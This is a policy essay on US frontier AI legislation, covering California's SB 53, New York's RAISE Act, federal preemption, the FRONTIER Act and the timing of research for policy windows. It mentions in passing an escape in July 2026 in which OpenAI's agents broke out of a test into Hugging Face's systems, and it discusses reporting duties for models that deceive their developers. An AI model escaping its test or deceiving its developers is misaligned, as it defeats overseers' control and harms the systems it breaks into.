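SB 53 follows the Working Group most closely in what it requires developers to publish. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report with each new model. The law requires less disclosure than the Working Group wanted. Developers don't have to report how widely people use their models or where the training data came from, though another California law already required some disclosure about data.

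The rule that companies must follow their own frameworks also strengthens the whistleblower protections. The Working Group pointed out that an employee who saw a company release a model in breach of its own safety policy might have no legal protection, because the company had broken no law. Under SB 53, such a breach by a large developer is a violation, so an employee can report it. But the September amendments limited the protection to employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents. The committee noted that people hired to attack a model to find its weaknesses would have no protection.

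The Working Group wanted incident reports partly so that regulators could learn from near misses, as they do in other industries. The July text served that aim fairly well, because it covered any theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and any loss of control that damaged property. By September, theft and loss of control counted only if they killed or injured somebody. The earlier wording would probably have made it easier to classify an escape like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, as a reportable incident. A developer must still report a model that deceives it, even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

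Both sides quoted the Working Group on thresholds. In July the committee justified adding a revenue test by citing the group's view that training compute worked best as a first filter. The $100 million figure came from a proposal Anthropic had published on 7 July, nine days before the hearing. But the Working Group had cautioned against tests based on a company's size, since small developers such as DeepSeek can build influential and potentially risky models.

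The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups used that warning against the bill in September. They overstated their case by writing that SB 53 applied only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue. Smaller developers that used more than 10^26 operations to train a model also had to report incidents and publish basic information. Without the revenue test, the bill might still not have covered a company like DeepSeek, because its models would have had to exceed the compute threshold. But the groups were right that the bill's strictest duties depended on the revenue test, which the governor's experts had advised against.

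The Working Group had also asked for a way to revise thresholds, or to replace compute with a better measure. The July version of the bill would have let the attorney general do this by regulation. Under the final law, the state's Department of Technology instead recommends changes each year from 2027. Researchers can send it evidence on that schedule, but even a convincing study won't change the law unless legislators pass another bill.

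Outside assessment was weakened most. The July committee added annual audits by independent firms because it thought companies should not grade their own safety. It delayed the audits until 2030 because commenters on the Working Group's draft had warned that there were too few qualified auditors and no standards for their work. The September amendments removed the audits. SB 53 also gives no general legal protection to researchers who test models on their own initiative, although the Working Group recommended it and the companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice had promised something similar in July.

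Most of the surviving provisions on "trust" therefore have no matching provision on "verify". Wiener kept the report's recommendations on disclosure, which called for practices that several of the large companies already followed. When business groups objected, he dropped its recommendations on audits and contractors, which would have given outsiders more power over the companies.

### Why Newsom signed this bill

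SB 53 imposed much lighter requirements on companies than SB 1047 would have. It does not create a new regulator, forbid the release of a dangerous model, or require developers to be able to shut a model down. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about a tenth of what SB 1047 would have allowed for a first offence involving a model that cost $100 million to train. The committee called the September version "a very light-touch approach".

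SB 53 partly addresses Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 was too strict, but not his complaint that it ignored smaller models. The new bill kept the 10^26 threshold and added a test of company size. If the evidence about smaller models had decided the veto, Newsom should have had trouble signing SB 53 too.

Existing company practice made the bill easier to accept. Legislators noted in its findings that developers had already promised to write safety protocols and release the results of risk assessments. Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only cautious support, endorsed SB 53 and told the committee that the bill "would formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other developers already followed. It also argued that without a law, competition might tempt companies to cut back on these practices.

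SB 53 resembles the law Anthropic had asked for in a July 2024 letter at least as much as it resembles the Working Group's report. It leaves the content of safety plans to each company and punishes false statements about them. It also gives developers 15 days to report an incident, which Anthropic had requested and legislators had refused in 2024. Legislators already had that request when they wrote SB 53, but other developers probably wanted the same terms, so the similarity does not prove that the letter was the source.

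Opposition was also milder. The Chamber of Commerce asked for changes instead of rejecting the bill, and no major AI developer appeared under its own name on the committee's list of opponents, though trade groups to which such companies belong did. The Assembly passed SB 53 on 12 September by 45 votes to 7, compared with 48 to 16 for SB 1047. The Senate's analysts recorded the 45–7 count before the roll call was available, so it may not be final, but a few more votes against would still leave the total well below SB 1047's 16.

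Newsom had his own reasons to want a law. In 2024 he had said that California would not abandon its responsibility, and the experts he appointed had now given him a framework. When he released their report, his office contrasted it with President Trump's support for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Signing a modest bill let him keep his promise and show that the state could regulate AI despite federal efforts to stop it.

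These explanations are only partly alternatives to the report's influence, because the report may have worked through some of them. A bill that follows the advice of a governor's own experts is easier for him to sign and harder for opponents to call reckless. Anthropic cited the Working Group in its letter of support, and the trade groups cited it in asking for amendments, so both accepted it as a standard for judging the bill. Even without the report, a bill that mostly asked companies to describe what they already did would probably have had a good chance in 2025. The report's most likely effects were on which duties Wiener added in July, how quickly he could add them, and how easily Newsom could explain his change of position.

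Other evidence supports this modest estimate. SB 1047 already included safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblower protections. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged that legislators in Illinois and New York were considering published safety protocols and annual audits before the Working Group finished. SB 53 also kept CalCompute, which was not among the Working Group's main principles. The threshold amendment is better evidence of influence, because the committee cited specific passages that had changed its view of what was missing.

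One case is not enough to tell how often research commissioned after a failed bill affects the next one. This case was also unusually favourable, because Newsom, who would decide on the next bill, chose the authors, the legislature was in the first year of a two-year session, and the sponsor of the old bill was ready with a new one. If a university team had published the same recommendations uninvited, the trade groups would have had less reason to quote them and Newsom would have had no obligation to respond.

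Timing also helped the Working Group, although its final report was ready only after one chamber had voted. A final report in late September would have come too late for SB 53. Even a report on 5 September would have given Wiener only one week to use it before the Assembly voted. By then the amendments were coming so quickly that the Office of Senate Floor Analyses still reproduced a letter from the bill's sponsors praising the attorney general's power to revise the thresholds, a power that the latest amendments had removed.

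### New York and the question of auditors

New York offers a rough comparison because its legislators had no commission of their own. They passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June 2025, five days before the Working Group's final report. Like SB 53, it required large developers to write safety protocols and report serious incidents. The legislators could consult SB 1047 and the Working Group's draft report, but they arrived at similar duties without the final version.

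The versions that the California committee compared in July differed mainly in how strict they were.

| Subject | RAISE Act, as the committee described it in July 2025 | SB 53, as the legislature passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Time to report a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |
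| Independent audits | Yes | No |
| Public report on each new model | No | Yes |
| Regular review of who is covered | No | Yes, through annual recommendations |

The committee linked to the first amended version of the New York bill, so its description of the audits may not match the text legislators passed. It dropped that description from its September analysis but kept the rest of the comparison.

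Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite much of it along the lines of SB 53. The agreed version kept the 72-hour limit but cut the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York's legislators had acted before the California report was finished, so any influence the Working Group had on the final law probably came through SB 53, including the concessions Wiener made before it passed.

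California's argument about outside assessors continued in two other bills, introduced in February 2025 and carried into 2026. The July committee had noted that one of them, AB 1405, faced the same complaint about a shortage of auditors. In its 2025 form, the bill would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and meet standards of conduct and independence. That addresses the objection that had delayed SB 53's audits, since it makes little sense to require an audit before anyone has decided who is qualified to do it.

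SB 813 tried to encourage outside assessment of AI developers rather than require it. As introduced, it would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify developers, and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits over harm. The Working Group had made the related argument that companies could reduce their exposure to lawsuits by disclosing their practices and letting outsiders check them. But it had valued outside evaluation largely because evaluators without commercial ties to a developer could be frank, and an organisation that earns its income by certifying developers has a reason to be lenient with them.

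## Do ideas that missed the federal window of 2023 return later?

Congress passed no law on frontier AI after attention surged in 2023, and Biden's executive order of that year lasted only until January 2025. States then wrote the binding rules, while federal officials spent much of 2025 and 2026 trying to override them. In July 2026 two House members introduced the FRONTIER Act, which includes several duties that researchers had proposed in 2023. The bill brought those ideas back to the agenda, but Congress had not passed it by early December.

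### Federal attempts to override the states

Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Technology companies want it because without it they must follow different rules in different states. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA's economist expects from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions.

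Supporters of preemption first tried to attach it to bills that Congress was likely to pass anyway. In 2025 they added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to that summer's budget bill, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that a second attempt, in the defence bill for fiscal year 2026, also failed.

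Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. He directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework, asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sought comments on a statement that federal rules could override a law like Colorado's 2024 AI Act where the two conflict.

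Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these measures is a statute. Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that the administration has no power to preempt state law by itself. He is probably right about the order, since a president can't repeal a state's law by instructing his own officials.

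The administration could still discourage states from passing laws. In February 2026 a White House office wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a Republican-sponsored bill that would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

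### Did a second window open in 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. That same week, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, called the escape "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" and cited it as a reason to pass the bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

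The solution predated the problem it was attached to. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June that already required developers to report incidents. The bill's new emergency powers, which the June draft lacked, probably predate the news too, since they fill about sixteen pages with hearings, deadlines and appeals, and House lawyers had a finished text by 22 July.

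Obernolte and Trahan also had time to revise their proposal. The Washington Examiner reported in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) that the June draft, called the Great American AI Act, met opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose its preemption clause. Whitford (2026) reported in *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption* that the July bill took account of such criticism. Critics who wrote in the seven weeks between the two texts reached the sponsors before they settled the wording.

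Politicians' positions shifted in September. In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, external auditors and board oversight. The Associated Press reported that Trump described it as a way for companies to "self-police".

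The accord could help or hinder legislation. Companies that have accepted external auditors will find it harder to argue that a law requiring them is unworkable. But a signed accord also gives officials a reason to think they have fixed the problem, which Kingdon noted can close a policy window.

The November elections gave Democrats control of Congress, with majorities of 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that 56 percent of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, and that voters passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres.

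The exit poll is weak evidence of demand for a law on frontier models. Its question combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of their electricity and water use, so a voter worried about power bills and a voter worried about rogue agents could give the same answer. In an October survey, 66 percent of registered voters wanted more regulation of AI, but that could mean anything from child safety rules to a ban. The election gave Democrats control of the committees, but it did not show which AI bill voters wanted them to pass.

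In Herweg and colleagues' terms, the agenda window was clearly open by the autumn, but the decision window was only partly open. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that eleven bills split off from the June draft had cleared the House Science Committee but none had reached the House floor. Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined package in December. By late November, he and Trahan no longer agreed on the text.

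### What changed between June and November

The June draft and the July bill, H.R. 9925, differ in more than length. The comparison below uses the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft and the text of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| Subject | Discussion draft, 4 June | H.R. 9925, 23 July |
|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Laws that specifically target the development of AI models | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting |
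| Length of preemption | Three years | No end date |
| Companies with the main duties | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending, both over three years |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Outside checks | Licensed private assessors | A yearly compliance audit, plus licensed assessors for the very largest developers |
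| Federal power to stop a model | No veto over release | Emergency orders |
| Whistleblowers | Protection from retaliation | No section on them |

The preemption clause covers fewer subjects in the July bill, H.R. 9925, but it would last until Congress repealed it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who wrote HB 286, as objecting on 1 December that "Three years is a lifetime in AI." By that reasoning, a clause with no end date should worry him more on the subjects it still covers.

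The clause also has two problems of scope. First, it is unclear whether it covers existing laws. It forbids states to impose "new substantive obligations", which a court could take to mean that existing laws survive, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law it targets. Second, the clause protects anyone who builds an AI model, while the federal duties apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers below that threshold would have no federal duties, and states could not require them to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks. Newsom had objected to SB 1047 partly because it ignored smaller models, and this clause would stop states from filling that gap.

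On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal rules and override weaker ones. A state could require incident reports within 24 hours, for example, but the federal 72-hour limit would replace California's 15-day limit. The comparison would be harder if a state allowed more time but covered more kinds of incident, because someone would have to decide whether its law was more protective overall. Trahan has not released the full text, so it is unclear who would decide.

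Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting, and would add disclosure and audit duties for companies whose AI develops its own successors largely without people, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Obernolte has not endorsed the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. The election is the most likely explanation for the revision. In July, Democrats needed Republican votes in the House and could offer preemption in exchange. From January, they will need Republican votes only in the Senate. A floor would give industry little of what it wanted from preemption. Matt Schruers, CCIA's president, told the panel on 1 December that the real question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach or not".

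### Where the bill's duties came from

Scott Peters, a California Democrat and co-sponsor, credited "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" with improving the bill but named none of them, so the origins of its duties have to be inferred from dates and wording. Most of the earlier proposals appeared in state bills or in the 2023 papers.

| Duty in H.R. 9925 | Earlier versions | What changed |
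|---|---|---|
| Coverage of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Anderljung and colleagues (July 2023); Biden's order (October 2023) | Fine-tuning by the developer now counts towards the total |
| Testing models against risk thresholds before deciding on release or internal use | Shevlane and colleagues (May 2023) | Developers set their own thresholds |
| A published framework for catastrophic risks, which the company must follow | Anthropic's July 2024 letter; SB 53 (2025) | A federal official sets minimum requirements |
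| Incident reports within 72 hours | SB 1047 (2024); RAISE Act (2025) | Reports go to the Commerce Department |
| Yearly independent audits | SB 1047; the July 2025 text of SB 53 | Audits begin a year after enactment |
| Licensed private assessors | California's SB 813 (2025) | Immunity from lawsuits goes to the assessor |
| Registration with the government | Anderljung and colleagues | Companies register, not models |

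H.R. 9925 most closely resembles California's SB 53. It defines a catastrophic risk with the same casualty and damage figures, and it has the same exception for deception that a test was designed to provoke. The June draft also shared SB 53's deadlines for reporting incidents. The sponsors had obviously studied the state laws, since they were trying to displace them. The ideas of 2023 seem to have reached Congress mostly through the states, which had turned papers into clauses that federal drafters could adapt.

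Some provisions returned in H.R. 9925 in a stronger form than in California's SB 53. SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, while H.R. 9925 would also require them to report an escape that hurt nobody. H.R. 9925 also brings back audits, which opponents had got removed from SB 53. If these provisions pass, they will be an exception to the pattern Freitas-Groff saw in Congress, where failed proposals often passed later in a weaker form.

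The sponsors also responded to the complaint that there were too few qualified auditors. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed assessor, called an independent verification organisation, to judge whether their precautions are adequate. This requirement would take effect no earlier than a year after the government licensed the first assessor able to do the work. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on whether there were enough assessors and whether they were independent of the industry.

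Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, considers the licensed assessors the bill's main strength, because their methods can change while the statute stays the same. But the assessors would also have to decide the hardest question, whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill treats a developer's precautions as adequate if they do, and there is no accepted way to measure either. An official would have 180 days to write the rules for assessors and would have to rely on whatever research existed by then.

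That official would be a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, objects that a single line in the definitions establishes the position, even though the under secretary would write the rules, license the assessors and review the incident reports. The June draft had given similar work to the existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation and authorised $100 million a year for it.

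The Under Secretary could also raise, but not lower, the thresholds that decide which models and companies the bill covers. If better algorithms let developers build equally dangerous models with less computation, as Hooker and Kutterer expected, the Under Secretary could not bring those models under the law without another act of Congress, even with a conclusive study. The California Working Group had asked for thresholds that officials could adapt to such evidence.

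### Licensing and other ideas that stayed out

Licensing, which Altman and two senators had proposed, is the most prominent idea of 2023 that did not return in H.R. 9925. The bill requires licences only for assessors. A large developer must file a statement of its owners, addresses and contacts every year and pay a fee, but no official decides whether it may train or release a model. IAPP's *A view from DC* made the same observation about the June draft, which relied on private audits after training.

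The emergency orders come closer to licensing, but they put the burden of proof on the government. A licensing regime makes the developer show that a model is safe enough before release. Under H.R. 9925, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse within 45 days, or possibly sooner if the developer asked for a hearing. A final order would last 90 days and could continue only with a new finding. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

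The section gives the government a new power to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, but it bars every other federal official, including the president, from doing so by any other route. A future president could not, for instance, stretch an old statute to halt a dangerous model, as Biden used one to demand reports.

Licensing is probably absent because it never got through a state legislature. The ideas that came back had sponsors, legal wording and some record of company support, while licensing had only hearings and a proposal. Companies could also accept registration, which is roughly licensing without the power to refuse a licence.

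Other ideas returned in separate bills. The Future of Life Institute's March 2023 call for a pause reappeared in September 2026 in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to oversee it, which also revives the idea of a dedicated agency. Trahan's draft CLAIM Act and a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would let people sue over harm done by AI agents. According to National Law Review, Democrats still disagree about licensing, and one proposal would give AI companies a federal charter like a bank's. Specialists are building acceptance for these ideas, which Kingdon calls "softening up", and it is too early to call them dead.

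### The calendar from December 2026 to 2029

H.R. 9925 will lapse if it has not passed when the 119th Congress ends in early January 2027. Trahan or another member would then have to reintroduce it, with a new number and new committee referrals.

| Date | Event | Consequence for a frontier AI law |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | Defence bill for fiscal year 2027 | Members of both parties want to add limits on chip exports |
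| January 2027 | The 120th Congress convenes | Unfinished bills start again; Democrats take over the committees |
| Late 2027 | Next defence and spending bills | A possible vehicle for provisions that could not pass alone |
| 2028 | Presidential and congressional campaigns | Less time and less willingness to compromise |
| January 2029 | Trump's term ends | A different president holds the veto |

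The defence bill is the last predictable opening of 2026. Congress passes one every year, so members attach measures that might not pass on their own. Lau and colleagues report that leaders of both parties in the House support adding chip restrictions to this one, after a scandal over Nvidia's sales to China. The FRONTIER Act has no comparable momentum, and the dispute over preemption gives opponents an easy reason to keep it out of the bill.

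In the new Congress, 56 Senate Democrats would need at least four Republicans to pass most bills, because it takes 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block a final vote. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators, including eleven Republicans, and up to 290 House members, including about thirty Republicans. His administration has opposed binding safety mandates, though he might be more reluctant to veto a defence bill that contained one.

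Trahan's revision increases this difficulty. Floor preemption should please Democrats and the states, but it removes the concession that gave Republicans a reason to support new duties on companies. A bill could therefore pass the House easily in 2027 but be less likely to become law than the July version was.

National Law Review expects oversight to come before legislation, with hearings and demands for documents early in 2027. Democratic leaders of House committees have already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, though the companies have no legal duty to comply. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions. Researchers with evidence on incidents may find more interest in those hearings than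 in the bill.

The new members include Scott Wiener, who won a San Francisco seat in the House. His agenda includes independently verified safety standards, fines for breaking them and protection for whistleblowers. In 2025 he dropped independent audits from SB 53 to get it through the California legislature, and from January he can propose them in Congress.

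## How should researchers plan around windows?

Within days of the escape of OpenAI's agents, Representative Erin Houchin could cite it in support of the FRONTIER Act because its sponsors had already written most of the bill. Researchers could also finish their work before a window opens, but they may spend years preparing for a crisis that never comes, and people who work on AI policy disagree about whether early proposals help at all. Much of the disagreement depends on how many more windows they expect and how useful they think a study still is if it misses one.

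### Writing proposals before a crisis

In March 2026, four months before the escape, the London think tank Chatham House published a detailed case for preparing early. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that governments probably won't agree on binding international rules for AI until a disaster makes inaction untenable. The United States and China put national advantage first, international bodies have little power to enforce anything, and companies hold most of the information about what AI systems can do. After a disaster, officials have little time, so they mostly speed up procedures that already exist. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore want governments to draft "off-the-shelf" agreements in advance.

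Such a draft would settle the main obligations, the technical and political language, and how countries would check compliance. It would be modular, so that negotiators could pick the parts that suit a banking failure or a biological attack, and it would rely on existing enforcement bodies as far as possible. Wilkinson and colleagues give the example of a US-led text on phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases, which was ready years before countries adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. The text is a good precedent for drafting early, though no sudden disaster prompted the amendment.

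Their evidence on disasters comes from three cases. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, central banks and finance ministries could act fast because they already had the staff and powers. Governments built the Financial Stability Board out of an older forum, and it still coordinates financial regulation.

The second case is WannaCry, ransomware that infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017 and disrupted British hospitals. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was new but had enough technical credibility to coordinate the response, and the government later centralised its handling of cyber crises. Much less changed internationally, because no institution had jurisdiction or a procedure ready. WannaCry helped clarify that states should not attack hospitals, but the United Nations norms behind that idea dated from 2015.

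COVID-19 is a cautionary example. It killed more than 7 million people by official counts, yet governments improvised separately and blamed one another. Wilkinson and colleagues think the later Pandemic Agreement still lacks binding commitments on the most important points.

These cases don't show how much preparation contributed. Before COVID-19, the World Health Organization had an emergency committee and a formal way to declare an international emergency. It used both, but it lacked power and, in many countries, public trust. In 2008 the major economies had suitable institutions, but those economies were also all in trouble at once, and experts broadly agreed on the cause. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that such conditions matter, and they expect lasting rules mostly after events that hurt all the major powers and have an undeniable cause. By that standard, the break-in at Hugging Face,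 which mainly harmed one company, was unlikely to produce an international agreement, even if drafts were ready.

In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the blogger gabsherm argues that proposals written before a crisis determine most of what the US Congress passes after it. For example, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission published more than 80 recommendations nine months before the SolarWinds hack became public in 2020. A 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents drew heavily on them, and gabsherm estimates that the government carried out about 80 percent of them within five years. Similarly, Congress passed the PATRIOT Act within weeks of the attacks of September 2001, building it largely from surveillance proposals that had previously lacked political support.

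The third example is the 2008 bank rescue. According to gabsherm, the Treasury had drafted a three-page proposal months before the crisis, but this seems to merge two documents. In April 2008, Treasury officials wrote a contingency memo called "Break the Glass" that set out several options. The three-page bill dates from September. Congress expanded it a great deal, and the House rejected one version before passing another. The Treasury asked for money to buy troubled assets, then used much of it to buy stakes in banks, which was another option in the April memo. The memo's range of options was therefore probably more useful than any single text would have been.

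As gabsherm acknowledges, outside researchers can learn less from these precedents than government officials can, because all three laws came out of relationships inside government. Congress set up the Solarium Commission, for example, and two members of Congress chaired it. For outsiders, gabsherm suggests getting to know legislative staff over several years, keeping proposals short enough to anchor a negotiation, and circulating clear definitions of the problem before anyone needs them. These suggestions are plausible but mostly untested. The post is the first in a series meant to test them, and gabsherm writes that very little work exists on the question in any field.

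The examples also leave out drafts that nobody used, so they can't show what share of early work gets used. Preparation helps bad proposals as much as good ones. Critics of the PATRIOT Act would say that its surveillance powers passed because they were ready when few legislators had time to examine them.

### Saving influence for a later window

Anton Leicht, a policy specialist at the think tank KIRA, argues in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024) that people worried about advanced AI tried to do too much in the window that opened after ChatGPT. He objects that advocates asked for binding rules on dangerous capabilities that mostly did not exist yet, though he does not dispute that the risks are real.

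To justify strict rules on a future technology, advocates have to describe vivid dangers. They usually hedge, but the hedges get lost in short meetings and press coverage, and officials remember the dire scenario. If the harm doesn't arrive when officials expected it, they discount the next warning, which may be better founded. Leicht thinks this happened with AI and biological weapons, where some decision-makers came to see the danger as too urgent and advocates lost credibility when studies suggested that current models gave limited help. Early rules also impose burdens immediately, while nobody notices the future accidents they prevent.

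Leicht's other concern is political. To save the EU AI Act, safety advocates had to side with a broad coalition whose other demands were unpopular with industry and the right. In California, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported them, which made it easy for critics to portray SB 1047 as an attempt to slow AI down. The bill's opponents also got to know each other and learned which arguments worked. Leicht would have used the first window to create and protect expert bodies such as the AI safety institutes, which met little resistance and could advise governments with authority when the next window opened.

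Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, answered Leicht in *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (2025). He argues that a serious bill will draw opposition whenever it is introduced, so delay only postpones the fight. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI safety, and some of them would notice any bill that threatened their employers. And if experts warned of catastrophe for years without proposing a law, people would doubt that they meant it.

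California has since provided a partial test. Leicht suspected that the opponents of SB 1047 would return quickly and be more effective the second time, but SB 53 met much milder opposition the next year. As Green-Lowe would expect, the failure of an ambitious bill did not ruin the chances of a later one. But SB 53 required much less of companies, in line with Leicht's advice to avoid damaging fights, so its result doesn't show that a strict bill would have done better on a second attempt.

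Federal events support Leicht more clearly. Trump revoked Biden's executive order, but the American safety institute survived under a new name with a narrower mission. The British institute also outlasted a change of government. In the comments on his post, Green-Lowe himself says it was careless to push for an order that only one party supported. He thinks advocates should insist on sponsors from both parties, a condition the FRONTIER Act meets.

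Leicht's advice depends on another window opening, preceded by harms large enough to get attention but small enough to recover from. The break-in at Hugging Face was roughly that kind of harm. He concedes that his argument is weaker if dangerous abilities could appear suddenly, without such warning. He also says people who thought 2023 was their only chance should, if anything, have pushed harder.

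### Does the field have enough proposals already?

Green-Lowe thinks most researchers are working on the wrong part of the problem. In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, the series that includes his reply to Leicht, he estimates that the United States has three AI governance researchers for every advocate, and he would reverse the ratio. He thinks people already understand the main problem, which is that AI companies gain more from releasing a model early than they lose if it harms others. He argues that changing this takes political pressure and that another paper adds little.

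Green-Lowe calls a proposal "orphaned" when nobody has worked out the details or taken it to anyone who could adopt it. One example is a 2020 proposal that AI companies promise in advance to share most of any enormous profits with the rest of humanity. The researchers suggested rates, but he says nobody had drafted a clause that a company could add to its charter or asked a particular company to adopt one.

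His other reason for urgency is how long regulation takes. In May 2025 he estimated that even a bill with strong bipartisan support would probably not produce working regulations before October 2027, because Congress would have to pass it and an agency would then have to hire staff, write rules and give companies time to adjust. Without that support, he thought, advocates might need three years just to build a movement, and the rules would begin to affect companies around 2030.

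Academics were nearly absent from senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023, which is some evidence for his complaint that research seldom reaches decision-makers. *Best practices already exist*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes a similar case about well-known measures. Its example is that no government requires the screening of synthetic DNA orders, which is meant to stop people from buying the ingredients of a pathogen.

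Green-Lowe has an interest in the conclusion, since he describes the start of his series as partly a fundraiser for his organisation. He could still be right, but his ratio is weak evidence of where one more person would do the most good. It would be more useful to know how many proposals fail because nobody promotes them and how many fail because nobody can answer basic questions about them.

At least some proposals have run into unanswered questions, such as where to set SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold and how the FRONTIER Act's assessors should measure catastrophic risk. *Position* (2024), a paper on technical AI governance, warns that badly designed registration, disclosure or approval rules could burden research and favour large companies without making products safe. It calls for targeted technical research so that governments can put current proposals into effect.

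The orphaned proposals need a good deal of practical research. Somebody has to find out what an inspection would cost, which department could run it, and what number belongs in the clause. Demonstrations also help advocates. *Best practices already exist* calls some research essential, and one paper, on AI agents that act against their operators, has featured in most of its author's presentations to policymakers. There are probably plenty of general descriptions of AI risk by now, but little work that would settle a disputed clause. A team that wants lawmakers to use its answer should also set aside time, or assign a colleague, to take it to them.

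### How much evidence should lawmakers wait for?

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They argued that if policymakers choose a highly committal policy, the risks behind it "should meet a high evidentiary standard". They also proposed four projects:

- a taxonomy of the ways in which AI could cause harm
- research on the marginal risk of each, meaning the risk that AI adds to existing technology
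- a taxonomy of possible policies
- a blueprint that matches candidate policies to different conditions in society

One good reason to agree with them is that laws are hard to undo. Freitas-Groff found that policies that narrowly pass in state referendums are usually still in place decades later. If the same is true of other laws, a strict rule based on a mistake could also last for decades. The blueprint would also help officials prepare early, since they could look up a response once the conditions for it arose.

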